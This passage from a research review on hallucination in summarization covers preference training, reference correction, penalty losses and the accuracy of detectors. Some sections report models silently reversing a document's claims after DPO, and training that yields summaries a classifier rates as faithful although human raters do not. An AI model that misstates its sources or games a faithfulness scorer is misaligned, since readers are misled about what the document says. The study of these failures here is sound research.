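The measure is broader than hallucination. A refusal to summarize counts as unfaithful, and so does writing that a study "claims" something when the document says "confirmed". But a summary that reverses the document's conclusion is an intrinsic hallucination in the ordinary sense.

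#### The change after DPO

Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 are two families of open models whose developers have published the versions from successive stages of training. The models first learn from example responses with the log loss, then from preference pairs with DPO, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. The table shows the gap in percentage points after each stage.

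| Model | Log loss on examples | DPO | Final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

After DPO, the smaller Tulu model became less faithful only when summarizing claims it disagreed with. The share of faithful summaries fell from 89.6% to 70.1% for those claims and stayed at 96% for claims it agreed with. The gap between the two grew most on misinformation and prejudice, from 10.8 to 52.4 points, and did not grow on contested questions.

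The kind of error also changed. On misinformation and prejudice, the larger Tulu model reversed the document's claim without any warning in 6.2% of its summaries before DPO and 46.9% after. Cautious wording, which a reader could at least notice, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

Telling a model to report only what the document states does not reliably make its summaries faithful. Even with that instruction, GPT-4o wrote that a document had found evidence "refuting" the claim that radiation kills instantly at any dose, when the document made that very claim. The instruction helped most models, but it lowered the faithfulness of the final version of the smaller Tulu model from 73.2% to 68.0% on claims the model disagreed with.

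The documents are artificial, and their confident institutional tone may cause unusually severe errors. The researchers also gave seven models 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When the models were simply asked for a summary, between 37% and 46% of the outputs were unfaithful, but the usual fault was softened wording, and silent reversals almost disappeared.

#### The algorithm or the preference data

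*Emergent Unfaithfulness* proposes that the preference pairs cause the unfaithfulness. If a faithful summary of a harmful claim is the rejected response in some pairs, because repeating the claim looks unhelpful or unsafe, DPO trains the model to avoid such summaries. This avoidance may then generalize beyond harmful claims.

To examine the preferences themselves, the researchers used the reward model published by Tulu 3's developers to score a faithful and an unfaithful response for each document the models disagree with. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of comparisons on contested questions, 78.6% on misinformation and prejudice, and only 23.1% on false statements of plain fact, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. These responses came from fixed templates. The results were less favourable with real model outputs on misinformation and prejudice. One comparison found no significant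 preference. In another, which scored outputs from successive steps of DPO, the unfaithful responses had the higher average score at every step, and the difference was significant at all eight steps for the smaller OLMo model and at four of ten for the smaller Tulu model. The preferences therefore support faithfulness on contested questions and oppose it on plain facts, while the evidence on misinformation and prejudice is mixed.

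Safety training accounts for only part of the effect. The researchers trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Tulu 3's data and another on the same data without the examples in which the assistant refused, warned or moralized. Removing those examples reduced the gap after DPO from 40.4 to 32.9 points on misinformation and prejudice, but increased it from 20.8 to 25.0 on facts and mathematics. The overall gap barely changed, from 21.8 points to 20.2. In both runs, over 40% of the final gap was already there after training with the log loss, before preference training enlarged it.

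In a further experiment, the researchers kept DPO and changed the pairs. They went back to the smaller Tulu model as it was before preference training and ran DPO on 1,119 new pairs. In each one, the preferred response was a faithful summary of a document the model disagreed with, and the rejected response was an unfaithful one. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the published DPO model under the same conditions. (The earlier figure of 26.1 for that model comes from a test that also told it to be a helpful assistant.)

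The experiment shows that DPO does not have to produce a gap as large as the published model's, but it is weaker evidence that the new pairs taught faithfulness. Before any preference training, the same model had a gap of 6.3 points, and 88.4% of its summaries of claims it disagreed with were faithful. After DPO on the new pairs, that share was 86.7%. Most of the improvement over the published model could therefore come from leaving out the original preference data. The researchers did not test whether the retrained model had lost any of the safety or general ability that the original data was meant to provide.

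They also caution that their results do not show that DPO itself is the cause, since another algorithm might learn the same behaviour from the same preferences. Separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the preferences would require training copies of one model on identical preference data with different algorithms, which they leave to future work.

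## Whether faithful references would be enough

Studies that compare the log loss with another training signal often change the training summaries at the same time. Seethakantha and colleagues, for example, used different summaries for fine-tuning and for preference training. To separate the effect of the training signal from that of the summaries, researchers need to know whether log-loss training would produce a faithful summarizer if every reference were faithful.

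An ideal model would be exactly as faithful as its references, so the four views disagree only about real networks trained on limited data. If the references are at fault, correcting them should remove most hallucinations, and more data or a larger network should remove most of the rest. If models need examples of wrong summaries, a penalty on false text should reduce errors even when the references are clean. Supporters of sequence-level training expect some errors to remain after the references are corrected, because the model is still never trained to continue its own text. Supporters of preference training also expect better references to help, but predict that a model would learn more from people's comparisons of summaries than from references written with the same effort.

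An earlier result suggests that faithful references alone would not be enough. The XSum systems that Maynez and colleagues studied distorted the article's content more than twice as often as the journalists did in the reference summaries, so imitation of the references cannot fully explain the systems' distortions.

### Correcting references instead of dropping them

Filtering makes the training set smaller as well as cleaner. Correcting the references keeps its size the same, which makes for a fairer test.

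In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, two senior medical students marked every hallucination they found in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients. The researchers removed or replaced the marked passages, fine-tuned Llama 2 70B once on the original summaries and once on the corrected ones, and had both versions summarize 20 new cases. The version trained on corrected summaries averaged 1.55 hallucinations per summary, compared with 2.60 for the other. Its summaries were about the same length and missed about the same number of key facts.

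Only the references changed, so this is direct evidence that they contribute to hallucination. More than half of the hallucinations remained, but this does not show that the log loss caused them, because 100 examples may be too few for the model to learn the task. With 20 cases and standard deviations of 2.39 and 1.99, part of the drop could also be chance.

The researchers also prompted GPT-4 without training it. It averaged 0.70 hallucinations with five original examples in the prompt, 0.40 with five corrected ones and 0.45 with none. Compared with using no examples, the original ones seem to have increased hallucinations, and the corrected ones reduced them only slightly.

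#### Rewriting by software

Labeling 200 summaries for that study took each annotator 70 hours, so correcting a large dataset requires software. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022) describes a system that revises reference summaries of hospital admissions. Only 60% of the diagnoses, drugs and other medical items in those references also appear in the patient's notes.

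The system first matches each reference sentence with up to five sentences from the notes. It accepts the sentence if the notes contain all its medical items and are similar enough to it in meaning, which was true of 41% of sentences. A second network rewrites the others. The researchers trained this network by corrupting supported sentences, for instance by swapping in the wrong drug, and having it restore the originals. It writes ten versions of each unsupported sentence, and the system picks one using an automatic score.

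One original sentence said that a patient was coughing and had received two cough medicines. The notes mentioned the cough but neither medicine. The rewritten sentence kept the cough, dropped the medicines and added a breathing aid from the notes.

The researchers then trained summarizers on different versions of the references. The table gives the share of medical items in the new summaries that the notes did not support, the share of sentences that an entailment classifier accepted, and the share of the references' supported items that the summaries included.

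| Treatment of the references | Unsupported items | Sentences accepted | Supported items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Unsupported items left out of the loss | 33.8% | 55.0% | 47.7% |
| Poorly supported references dropped | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Unsupported sentences replaced with sentences from the notes | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
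| Unsupported sentences rewritten, staying close to the notes | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten more freely | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Rewriting the references cut the share of unsupported items by about 90%, even though the summarizers were still trained with the ordinary log loss. This is the strongest evidence that bad references can cause most hallucinations, at least on a very noisy dataset. The figure probably overstates the improvement, because the same method of matching medical items was used to choose which sentences to rewrite and then to score the results. A clinician who read summaries for ten patients rated their consistency with the notes at 1.5 out of 5 after ordinary training, 3.2 after filtering and 3.5 after the freer rewriting.

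The summarizer was not trained on negative examples, but the rewriting network was, through an unlikelihood term on corrupted sentences. When the researchers removed all the negative examples from the rewriting network's training, the share of accepted sentences fell from 76.3% to 72.4%, still far above the 48.4% for the original references.

#### FactPEGASUS

Wan and Bansal (2022), in *FACTPEGASUS*, tried to make the training text more faithful from the start. PEGASUS learns during pretraining by writing important sentences that a program has removed from ordinary documents. The program picks sentences that share many words with the rest of the text, but such a sentence may not follow from the rest. In an article about a fire in Seattle, for example, it might pick a sentence about a fire in Denver. Wan and Bansal therefore scored each sentence by:

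ROUGE(sentence, rest of the document) + FactCC(sentence, rest of the document)

FactCC is a classifier that outputs 1 if the rest of the document supports a sentence and 0 if it does not. The program removes only the top-scoring sentence, and the network learns to write it.

For fine-tuning on XSum, they used a program to correct names, dates and numbers in the references that did not match the article. For example, it shortened "Mikel Arteta" to "Arteta" if the article mentioned only "Arteta". If it found no similar name in the article, it deleted the unsupported one along with closely linked words. They also tried a contrastive loss term, which made the network's representation of the article more similar to that of the reference than to those of false copies of the reference with swapped names.

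The ablation varies the references and the training signal separately. The table shows the share of XSum summaries in which Goyal and Durrett's classifier found an error.

| References | Log loss alone | Log loss and contrastive term |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Corrected | 39.0% | 38.9% |

Correcting the references lowered the error rate by about 20 points. Adding negative samples lowered it by less than 2 points with the original references and hardly at all with the corrected ones. This favours the view that the references are at fault, but the test of negative samples was weak, because swapped names only crudely imitate real errors and the contrastive term does not act directly on the probabilities of false words.

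The correction was also incomplete, because it checked only names, dates and numbers. In a test on 100 articles, people judged 39.7% of the full system's summaries factual, compared with 27.3% for the ordinary PEGASUS model and 29.3% for CLIFF. The remaining errors could come from the log loss or from faults the correction missed.

The new pretraining made little difference after fine-tuning on the uncorrected XSum references. Before fine-tuning, the error rate was 38.9% with the new pretraining and 43.6% with ordinary pretraining. Afterward, the rates were 59.3% and 60.0%. Errors began to increase after as few as ten uncorrected examples. Even the full system's error rate rose by 4.8 points during fine-tuning, compared with 8 points for BART.

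### Clean references with and without a penalty

Huang and colleagues came closest to directly testing whether faithful references would be enough. They trained language models on summaries with no detected hallucinations, then tested whether a penalty on false passages from other summaries improved the results.

They used summaries written by four language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, instead of human references. The models summarized articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and chat conversations from the SAMSum dataset. GPT-4o compared each summary with its source, explained its reasoning and copied out any unsupported passages. It found none in 64,219 summaries and at least one in the other 47,678.

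Most of the text in the unfaithful summaries was accurate. In those that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote for CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4o marked only 8% of the tokens as unfaithful on average, so penalizing every token would have mostly penalized correct ones.

#### Three ways to use the false passages

The baseline was ordinary log-loss training on the faithful summaries alone. The other methods also used the unfaithful summaries, giving them a weight ε between 0 and 1 and the faithful ones a weight of 1 − ε.

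Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the log loss on the marked tokens. If p is the probability of a false token, the two penalties are:

- gradient ascent: ε log p
- unlikelihood: −ε log(1 − p)

Both terms fall as the false token becomes less probable, but their gradients differ. The gradient with respect to the token's score is ε(1 − p) for gradient ascent and εp for unlikelihood. The table shows these gradients for a false "Fifty", without the factor ε.

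| Probability of "Fifty" | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Gradient ascent pushes hardest against words that already have very low probability under the model, and its loss has no lower limit. Unlikelihood training pushes hardest against words the model is likely to write, and the push weakens as they become improbable. This probably explains why gradient ascent helped only at a very small weight, 0.01, and destroyed the models' ability to write coherent text at larger weights. Unlikelihood training still helped at a weight of 0.7.

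The third method, task vector negation, does arithmetic on the network's parameters. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. They then combined the changes:

new parameters = original + (1 − ε) × change from faithful summaries − ε × change from unfaithful summaries

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0 and rises to 1.4 in the faithful copy and 1.2 in the unfaithful copy. With ε at 0.3, its new value is 1.0 + 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.22. The method assumes that subtracting the unfaithful copy's change removes a tendency to hallucinate, but that change also includes whatever the copy learned about writing summaries in general.

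#### Results against clean references alone

The table gives G-Eval scores for the smallest and largest models. In G-Eval, GPT-4o rates each summary's consistency with the source, and the highest score is 5.

| Training | 1B, CNN/DailyMail | 1B, SAMSum | 1B, XSum | 8B, CNN/DailyMail | 8B, SAMSum | 8B, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss on faithful summaries | 4.14 | 4.04 | 3.88 | 4.73 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
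| With gradient ascent | 4.17 | 4.09 | 3.84 | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.63 |
| With unlikelihood | 4.31 | 4.17 | 4.10 | 4.80 | 4.75 | 4.70 |
| With task vector negation | 4.08 | 4.01 | 3.74 | 4.79 | 4.76 | 4.69 |

Unlikelihood training scored higher than the baseline on both G-Eval and AlignScore for all four models on all three datasets. In one SAMSum conversation, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons, and he tells her to text him the shop's address. A model trained only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address, while one with unlikelihood training wrote that he had asked for it.

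These results suggest that a better training signal can help even when the references are clean. But the gains were modest, at 0.06 to 0.24 points on G-Eval. With the log loss alone, the larger Llama model scored 0.55 to 0.71 points higher than the smaller one, so the choice of model mattered more than the penalty.

GPT-4o both labeled the training data and gave the G-Eval scores, so those scores could favour models trained to avoid the passages it flagged. AlignScore does not have this problem. BARTScore, a third measure, rose with unlikelihood training in nine of the twelve comparisons but fell with task vector negation in nearly all of them. Huang and colleagues consider BARTScore unsuitable here because their methods deliberately lower some word probabilities, and they draw no conclusions from it.

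GPT-4o's labels determined which summaries counted as clean, and Huang and colleagues call the accuracy of those labels an open question. If GPT-4o missed some hallucinations, the baseline was trained on them, and the penalty may have partly compensated for bad references. The penalized models also had information from 47,678 additional summaries. The study did not include preference training, a sequence-level reward or training on the original human references, so it doesn't show which signal works best or how much the cleaning itself helped.

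*TrueBrief* gives weaker support for a new signal, since DPO improved on ordinary fine-tuning only for the smaller models. Even for the smallest model, the advantage is doubtful. DPO scored 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.04, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.73 in the main table and 0.75 in an appendix table. The studies may have reached different results because *TrueBrief* inserted artificial errors into its wrong summaries, whereas Huang and colleagues used errors that models had made themselves.

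### Errors from error-free training data

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues assumes that every training response is valid, which for a summarizer means that every reference is faithful. It gives a minimum error rate that is substantial only if possible errors far outnumber valid responses, the model is well calibrated, and its probabilities poorly distinguish valid responses from errors.

The theorem's rule counts a response as valid if its probability is above a threshold, which is 1 divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. For example, a question about a birthday that never appears in the training data has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, if we ignore the option of saying "I don't know". A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as an error. Half the test set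 consists of valid responses, and the rule misclassifies all of them. The theorem then gives the model a minimum error rate of 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, the same as if it guessed at random.

A related result covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model trained on them should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided that the dataset is large and the model is calibrated. The number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others are missing from the data. An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), also concerns facts that are missing from the training data and cannot be worked out by a rule, such as who ate what, when and where.

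#### When the document contains the answer

A summarizer does not have to remember how many jobs were lost in Leeds, because the article gives the number. Suppose it must choose among 100 numbers, of which only "Forty" is correct. If the network uses the article well, it might give "Forty" a probability of 0.98 and share the rest equally among the other 99. "Forty" is then above the threshold of 1/99 and every wrong number is below it, so the classification is perfect and the theorem no longer implies any errors.

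Faithful references would also remove most of the incentive to guess a number that the article does not give. The references for such articles would also omit the number, so a model that guessed one would have a higher log loss. The argument from arbitrary facts therefore mostly does not apply here.

Even with faithful references, errors can arise if the network reads the document poorly. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The right completion depends on the first word, which is not in the model's input, so the model must be wrong at least half the time when the two prompts are equally common. A summarizer that fails to find a fact in a long article has a similar problem.

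A better model can avoid such errors. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correctly counted the Ds that DeepSeek-V3 had miscounted by first spelling out the word. In Huang and colleagues' study, larger models trained with the same loss were also more faithful.

Two other features of summarization weaken the theorem's guarantee. First, a long article may have more faithful summaries than a very short article has plausible unfaithful ones. The fraction that the formula subtracts would then be greater than 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Second, the theorem is about sampled responses, whereas summarizers often choose the most probable text. If the correct word is "Forty" and a model gives it a probability of 0.6 and "Fifty" 0.4, the model is wrong 40% of the time when it samples but always right when it picks the more probable word.

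The theorem gives a reason to doubt that clean references would eliminate every error. It does not show that many errors must remain, or that a penalty would work better than a network that reads more accurately.

### Separating bad references from a weak signal

The rewriting experiments show that changing the references can greatly reduce hallucinations with the same loss. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty can still help when the references are mostly clean. Roit and colleagues' comparison between filtering and an entailment reward separates the effects of the references and the loss less clearly, because their lenient classifier left many unfaithful references in the filtered data.

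Wan and Bansal's comparison has the right design but needs cleaner references and more realistic wrong summaries. A decisive version would give each document two references of similar length and detail, the original and one in which people had checked every claim. Researchers would train copies of the same network on each set, one with the log loss alone, one with a penalty on the network's own false passages, one with a reward for supported summaries, and one with preference training. Testing the preference view would also require as many hours of writing references as of comparing summaries.

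The experiment would have to vary the size of the network and the number of corrected references. If errors under the log loss kept falling towards zero as both increased, faithful references would be enough in practice. If errors levelled off while another training signal reduced them further on the same documents, the log loss would be the cause. Judges who had not supplied the training labels would need to count intrinsic and extrinsic errors separately, since a network that processes the source poorly should mostly distort it (intrinsic errors), while faults left in the references should mostly train the network to add information that isn't in the source (extrinsic errors).

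Checking the references would take the most work. At 70 hours for 200 summaries, each annotator would need about 3,500 hours to check 10,000 references.

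## Whether the gains are real: copying, omission and errors in the scorer

Comparisons of training methods depend on counting hallucinations, but the count can fall without the summaries getting better. A summarizer that copies whole sentences rarely misstates them, and one that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. If a classifier counts the hallucinations, training can also produce text that the classifier scores as faithful but a careful reader would not. Roit and colleagues' best model scored 94.7% with their classifier and 56.6% with human raters.

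### Copying

Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, asked people to judge sentences from several summarizers, excluding any that copied all or a continuous part of a source sentence. One summarizer, BERTSUM, scored 95.0% for faithfulness when trained on CNN/DailyMail and 60.5% when trained on XSum, where it used far more of its own wording. Annotators also agreed less on the XSum sentences, so errors in reworded text seem to be harder to catch. But XSum's references also contain more unsupported facts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of copying.

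Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed comparing each system with a control that copies just as much. They measured copying by coverage, the share of a summary's words that also occur in the source. They sorted a dataset's training pairs by the coverage of the reference, divided them into quarters, and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each quarter with the ordinary log loss. The four models copy to different degrees, and none was trained specifically for faithfulness. Plotting their faithfulness, as judged by humans, against their coverage gives a curve. A method is above the curve only if it is more faithful than a control with the same coverage.

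The table shows the results on Gigaword, where three crowd workers judged each system's summaries of 200 articles. The last column gives the control's estimated score at each system's coverage, interpolated linearly between the four control models.

| Model | Coverage | Judged faithful | Control at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, least extractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
| Control, second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
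| Control, third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Control, most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
| Ordinary BART, all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Token masking (Goyal and Durrett) | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Truncation and masking both beat ordinary training, but neither beat the control. On WikiHow, a collection of how-to instructions with one-sentence summaries, masking was above the curve and truncation was below it. The published WikiHow figures for the ordinary model differ between tables, so the Gigaword results are more reliable.

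Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from these methods comes from more extractive output. Their Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. Truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points and faithfulness by 3.8, but the control gains only about 0.6 points of faithfulness over the same range of coverage. Copying therefore explains little of truncation's gain over ordinary BART. The control is also a crude data filter, since a reference whose words mostly come from the source is less likely to contain outside facts. This may be why the model trained on the third quarter copied less than ordinary BART yet was more faithful. If so, truncation and masking did help, but no more than choosing references by word overlap would have. With 200 articles per system, the gaps of about one point between these methods and the control could also be due to chance.

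The selector did beat the control. For each article, it looks at the four control models' summaries and picks the least extractive one that a classifier accepts as faithful. Ladhak and colleagues had fine-tuned that classifier on their human judgements. When they chose summaries using the human judgements instead of the classifier, 98.0% of the chosen summaries were faithful, with coverage of only 63.6%. The four models, trained with the ordinary log loss, had therefore nearly always produced at least one faithful summary between them, and the difficulty was recognizing it.

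#### How fast faithfulness falls

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied copying within a single trained model. While the model writes, their program multiplies the probability of a summary by a penalty for every run of n words copied from the source:

penalty = 2^(−n²/h²)

With h set to 2, copying two consecutive words halves the probability, and copying four divides it by 16. Inverting the penalty rewards copying. The abstractiveness score is 1 minus the harmonic mean of five measures of overlap with the source. Four of these are the shares of the summary's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also appear in the source. The fifth is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.

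People then judged one sentence from each of 600 summaries per setting. Each cell in the middle three columns gives abstractiveness, then the share judged faithful. The last column comes from a trend line through all the settings.

| Training data | Copying rewarded | No adjustment | Copying penalized | Faithful at 50% abstractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 9.7% / 94.8% | 17.6% / 91.2% | 70.8% / 76.7% | 84.4% |
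| Multi-News, first 800 words | 26.8% / 82.2% | 37.0% / 73.5% | 76.2% / 53.5% | 68.9% |
| Multi-News, first 500 words | 33.6% / 73.5% | 45.9% / 66.5% | 79.7% / 46.5% | 64.4% |
| XSum | 55.8% / 53.7% | 80.8% / 45.3% | 88.3% / 40.7% | 56.7% |

For every 10 points that abstractiveness rose, faithfulness fell by about 3 points for the CNN/DailyMail model, 4 for XSum and 6 for Multi-News, a collection of news stories with summaries by professional editors. A training method that makes summaries 10 points less abstractive could therefore gain several points of faithfulness from copying alone.

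Copying does not account for the whole difference between datasets. At equal abstractiveness, the CNN/DailyMail model was still 28 points more faithful than the XSum model. One reason may be that references contain details missing from the input. The two Multi-News models had the same references, but one received less of each story, so its input lacked more of what the references reported. Dreyer and colleagues think this taught it to hallucinate more, which fits the view that the references are at fault.

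They also propose a combined score, (2 × faithfulness + abstractiveness)/3, which can hide a serious loss of faithfulness. When they penalized copying in the CNN/DailyMail model, the combined score rose from 66.7 to 74.7 while faithfulness fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. Reporting faithfulness and abstractiveness separately avoids this problem.

### Omission

A shorter summary can look more faithful even if the summarizer is no more reliable. Suppose each claim has a 10% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. Cutting a summary from five claims to three then raises its chance of being fully supported from 59% (0.9⁵) to 73% (0.9³). Roit and colleagues' smallest model did something similar when it halved the length of its summaries.

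Counting errors per claim removes this advantage, but a model can still lower its error rate by keeping only the easiest claims, such as the main event, and dropping figures and names that the article supports. Dropping an unsupported detail, by contrast, improves the summary. To distinguish the two cases, an evaluation has to measure how much of the important, supported content each summary keeps. The study that rewrote references for hospital summaries did this, and its more faithful summaries kept more of that content.

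Many evaluations do not measure whether a summary is useful. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) rank language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. They acknowledge that they do not measure usefulness, and that a model could avoid hallucination by copying the article.

### Automatic scores

Maynez and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between automatic scores and human judgements of faithfulness on their annotated XSum summaries. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The entailment score reached 0.431, ROUGE-1 reached 0.197, and a measure based on questions and answers reached only 0.044. One summary, about a Star Wars actor named James Davis, contained hallucinated content, but the only question the software generated was who had said he was locked in a caravan.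 The article gave the expected answer, "Davis", so the software found no error.

They then used entailment to choose one of four systems' summaries for each article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, partly because three of the four systems had much lower ROUGE scores. Training the entailment classifier further on the human judgements raised ROUGE-1 to 37.3 but hardly changed the share of faithful summaries (31.7%). A correlation of 0.431 was enough to find somewhat more faithful summaries, but more than two thirds of those chosen still contained a hallucination.

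An entailment score is easy to exploit because it ignores the reference. Every document implies its own first sentence, so a program that always copied that sentence would get a perfect score from an accurate classifier, even if the sentence missed the point of the article. Maynez and colleagues recommend reporting a reference-based measure such as ROUGE alongside entailment. That is a weak safeguard on CNN/DailyMail, where systems that copy also get good ROUGE scores.

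### How well current detectors agree with people

Most recent tests report balanced accuracy, which *HalluGuard* (2025) defines as the average of the share of supported claims that the detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A detector that accepts everything scores 50%, no matter how rare unsupported claims are.

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people mark the hallucinations in summaries by ten language models. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%. But the researchers had chosen articles whose summaries caused popular detectors to disagree, so the figure does not show how accurate detectors are on ordinary summaries.

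Tamber and colleagues retested detectors on FaithBench without the borderline cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 68.8%. The best detector averaged 77.4% over four collections. They then showed o3-mini nine other human-annotated summaries of the same article, which raised its FaithBench score to 84.0%. It still accepted 74 of the 396 summaries that contained clear, unwanted hallucinations. The method works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

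Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labeled 2,044 summary sentences. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% after they excluded sentences that were ambiguous or needed outside knowledge to verify. It caught 71% of the unfaithful sentences. The balanced accuracy may be slightly too high, because GPT-5 was one of five models whose disagreement with a label prompted the annotators to recheck it.

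The largest of these tests, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 79.5% for a system that combines the verdicts of three models. The best published single model, nimble-v4-max, scored almost exactly the same in November 2026. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells GauntletScore, but they released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the overall score. Progress on this test has been slow, as *HalluGuard* already listed a score of 77.6% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-32B in October 2025.

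| Test | Detector | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench, including borderline cases | GPT-4-Turbo | 57.7% |
| FaithBench, clear cases only | o3-mini | 68.8% |
| FaithBench, clear cases, with annotated summaries of the same article | o3-mini | 84.0% |
| Ding and colleagues' sentences, clear cases only | GPT-5 | 82.5% |
| LLM-AggreFact | GauntletScore | 79.5% |

The range from 58% to 84% reflects the choice of cases as much as the quality of the detectors. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, makes the general point that a detector's score also depends on the benchmark.

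Averages also hide large differences between kinds of summary. On the CNN/DailyMail part of LLM-AggreFact, GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its component models alone caught only 21. On the XSum part, GauntletScore caught 85% of the unsupported summaries but wrongly rejected 35% of the supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson note that XSum summaries paraphrase heavily. A detector that flags paraphrases as errors will give higher scores to any training method that makes a model copy more.

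#### What these error rates do to a measured gain

Across the 11 datasets, GauntletScore accepted an average of 81.9% of supported claims and rejected 77.2% of unsupported ones. If a detector with these rates checked a summarizer that gets 10% of its claims wrong, it would correctly flag 7.7% of all claims and wrongly flag another 16.3%, for a total of 24.0%. If better training halved the true error rate to 5%, the flagged share would fall to 21.1%.

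Now suppose training leaves the error rate at 10% but moves the wording closer to the source, so that the detector accepts 85% of the supported claims. The flagged share falls to 21.2%. Nobody could tell from the detector's output alone whether a summarizer makes half as many errors or makes the same number in wording closer to the source.

A developer who knows both rates can correct for them:

true error rate = (share flagged − a)/(b − a)

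Here a is the share of supported claims that the detector wrongly flags, and b is the share of unsupported claims that it catches. In the second case, a is 0.15 and b is 0.772, so the formula gives an error rate of about 10%, which shows that nothing improved. The correction works only if people measure a and b separately for each summarizer, because a change in style can alter both.

#### Errors in the human labels

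Researchers usually judge detectors by how well they match human labels, but annotators seem to accept many summaries that are mostly right, and may not apply the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) used five language models to judge summaries sentence by sentence and compared these judgements with single human labels for whole summaries. On two of four collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence judgements better than they matched the strict rule, whichever of the five models made the judgements. On the other two collections, this was true for three of the five models.

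In one collection, drawn from LLM-AggreFact without CNN/DailyMail, all five models flagged the same sentence in 40% of the summaries labeled faithful. A reviewer checked 28 of these sentences and found that 22 were unfaithful. HaluEval, the other collection with a consistent result, is harder to interpret because Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT, not people, as its annotator.

If human labels are lenient in this way, a detector can rank higher by missing isolated errors. A summarizer trained on such labels could also fail to learn to avoid a single invented detail in a long summary.

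### True details that the source lacks

Even a reader who makes no mistakes needs a rule for judging true statements that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues would allow such additions when they are helpful. They point out that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of those readers. Under a strict attribution test, the same additions count as errors.

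Ding and colleagues object that strict tests leave it unclear which sentences count as supported. Under the widely used AIS framework (Attributable to Identified Sources), annotators must judge what a "generic hearer" would understand, but they differ in what they know. In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. An annotator who follows golf would know that the winner receives a green jacket and would call the summary supported. Ding and colleagues put such sentences in a separate category, for claims that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. About 9% of the sentences in their collection belong to it.

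#### How many additions are true

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked the names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. Of 2,838 entities, 1,921 followed from the article and 55 misrepresented something in it. The other 862 came from outside the article; 441 of them were true, and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. For example, one article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART correctly called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

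Maynez and colleagues had found that more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Their annotators judged whole summaries, so one false detail made a summary count as wrong even if its other additions were true. The two figures are therefore compatible, though BART's additions may also have been more accurate than those of the older systems in their study.

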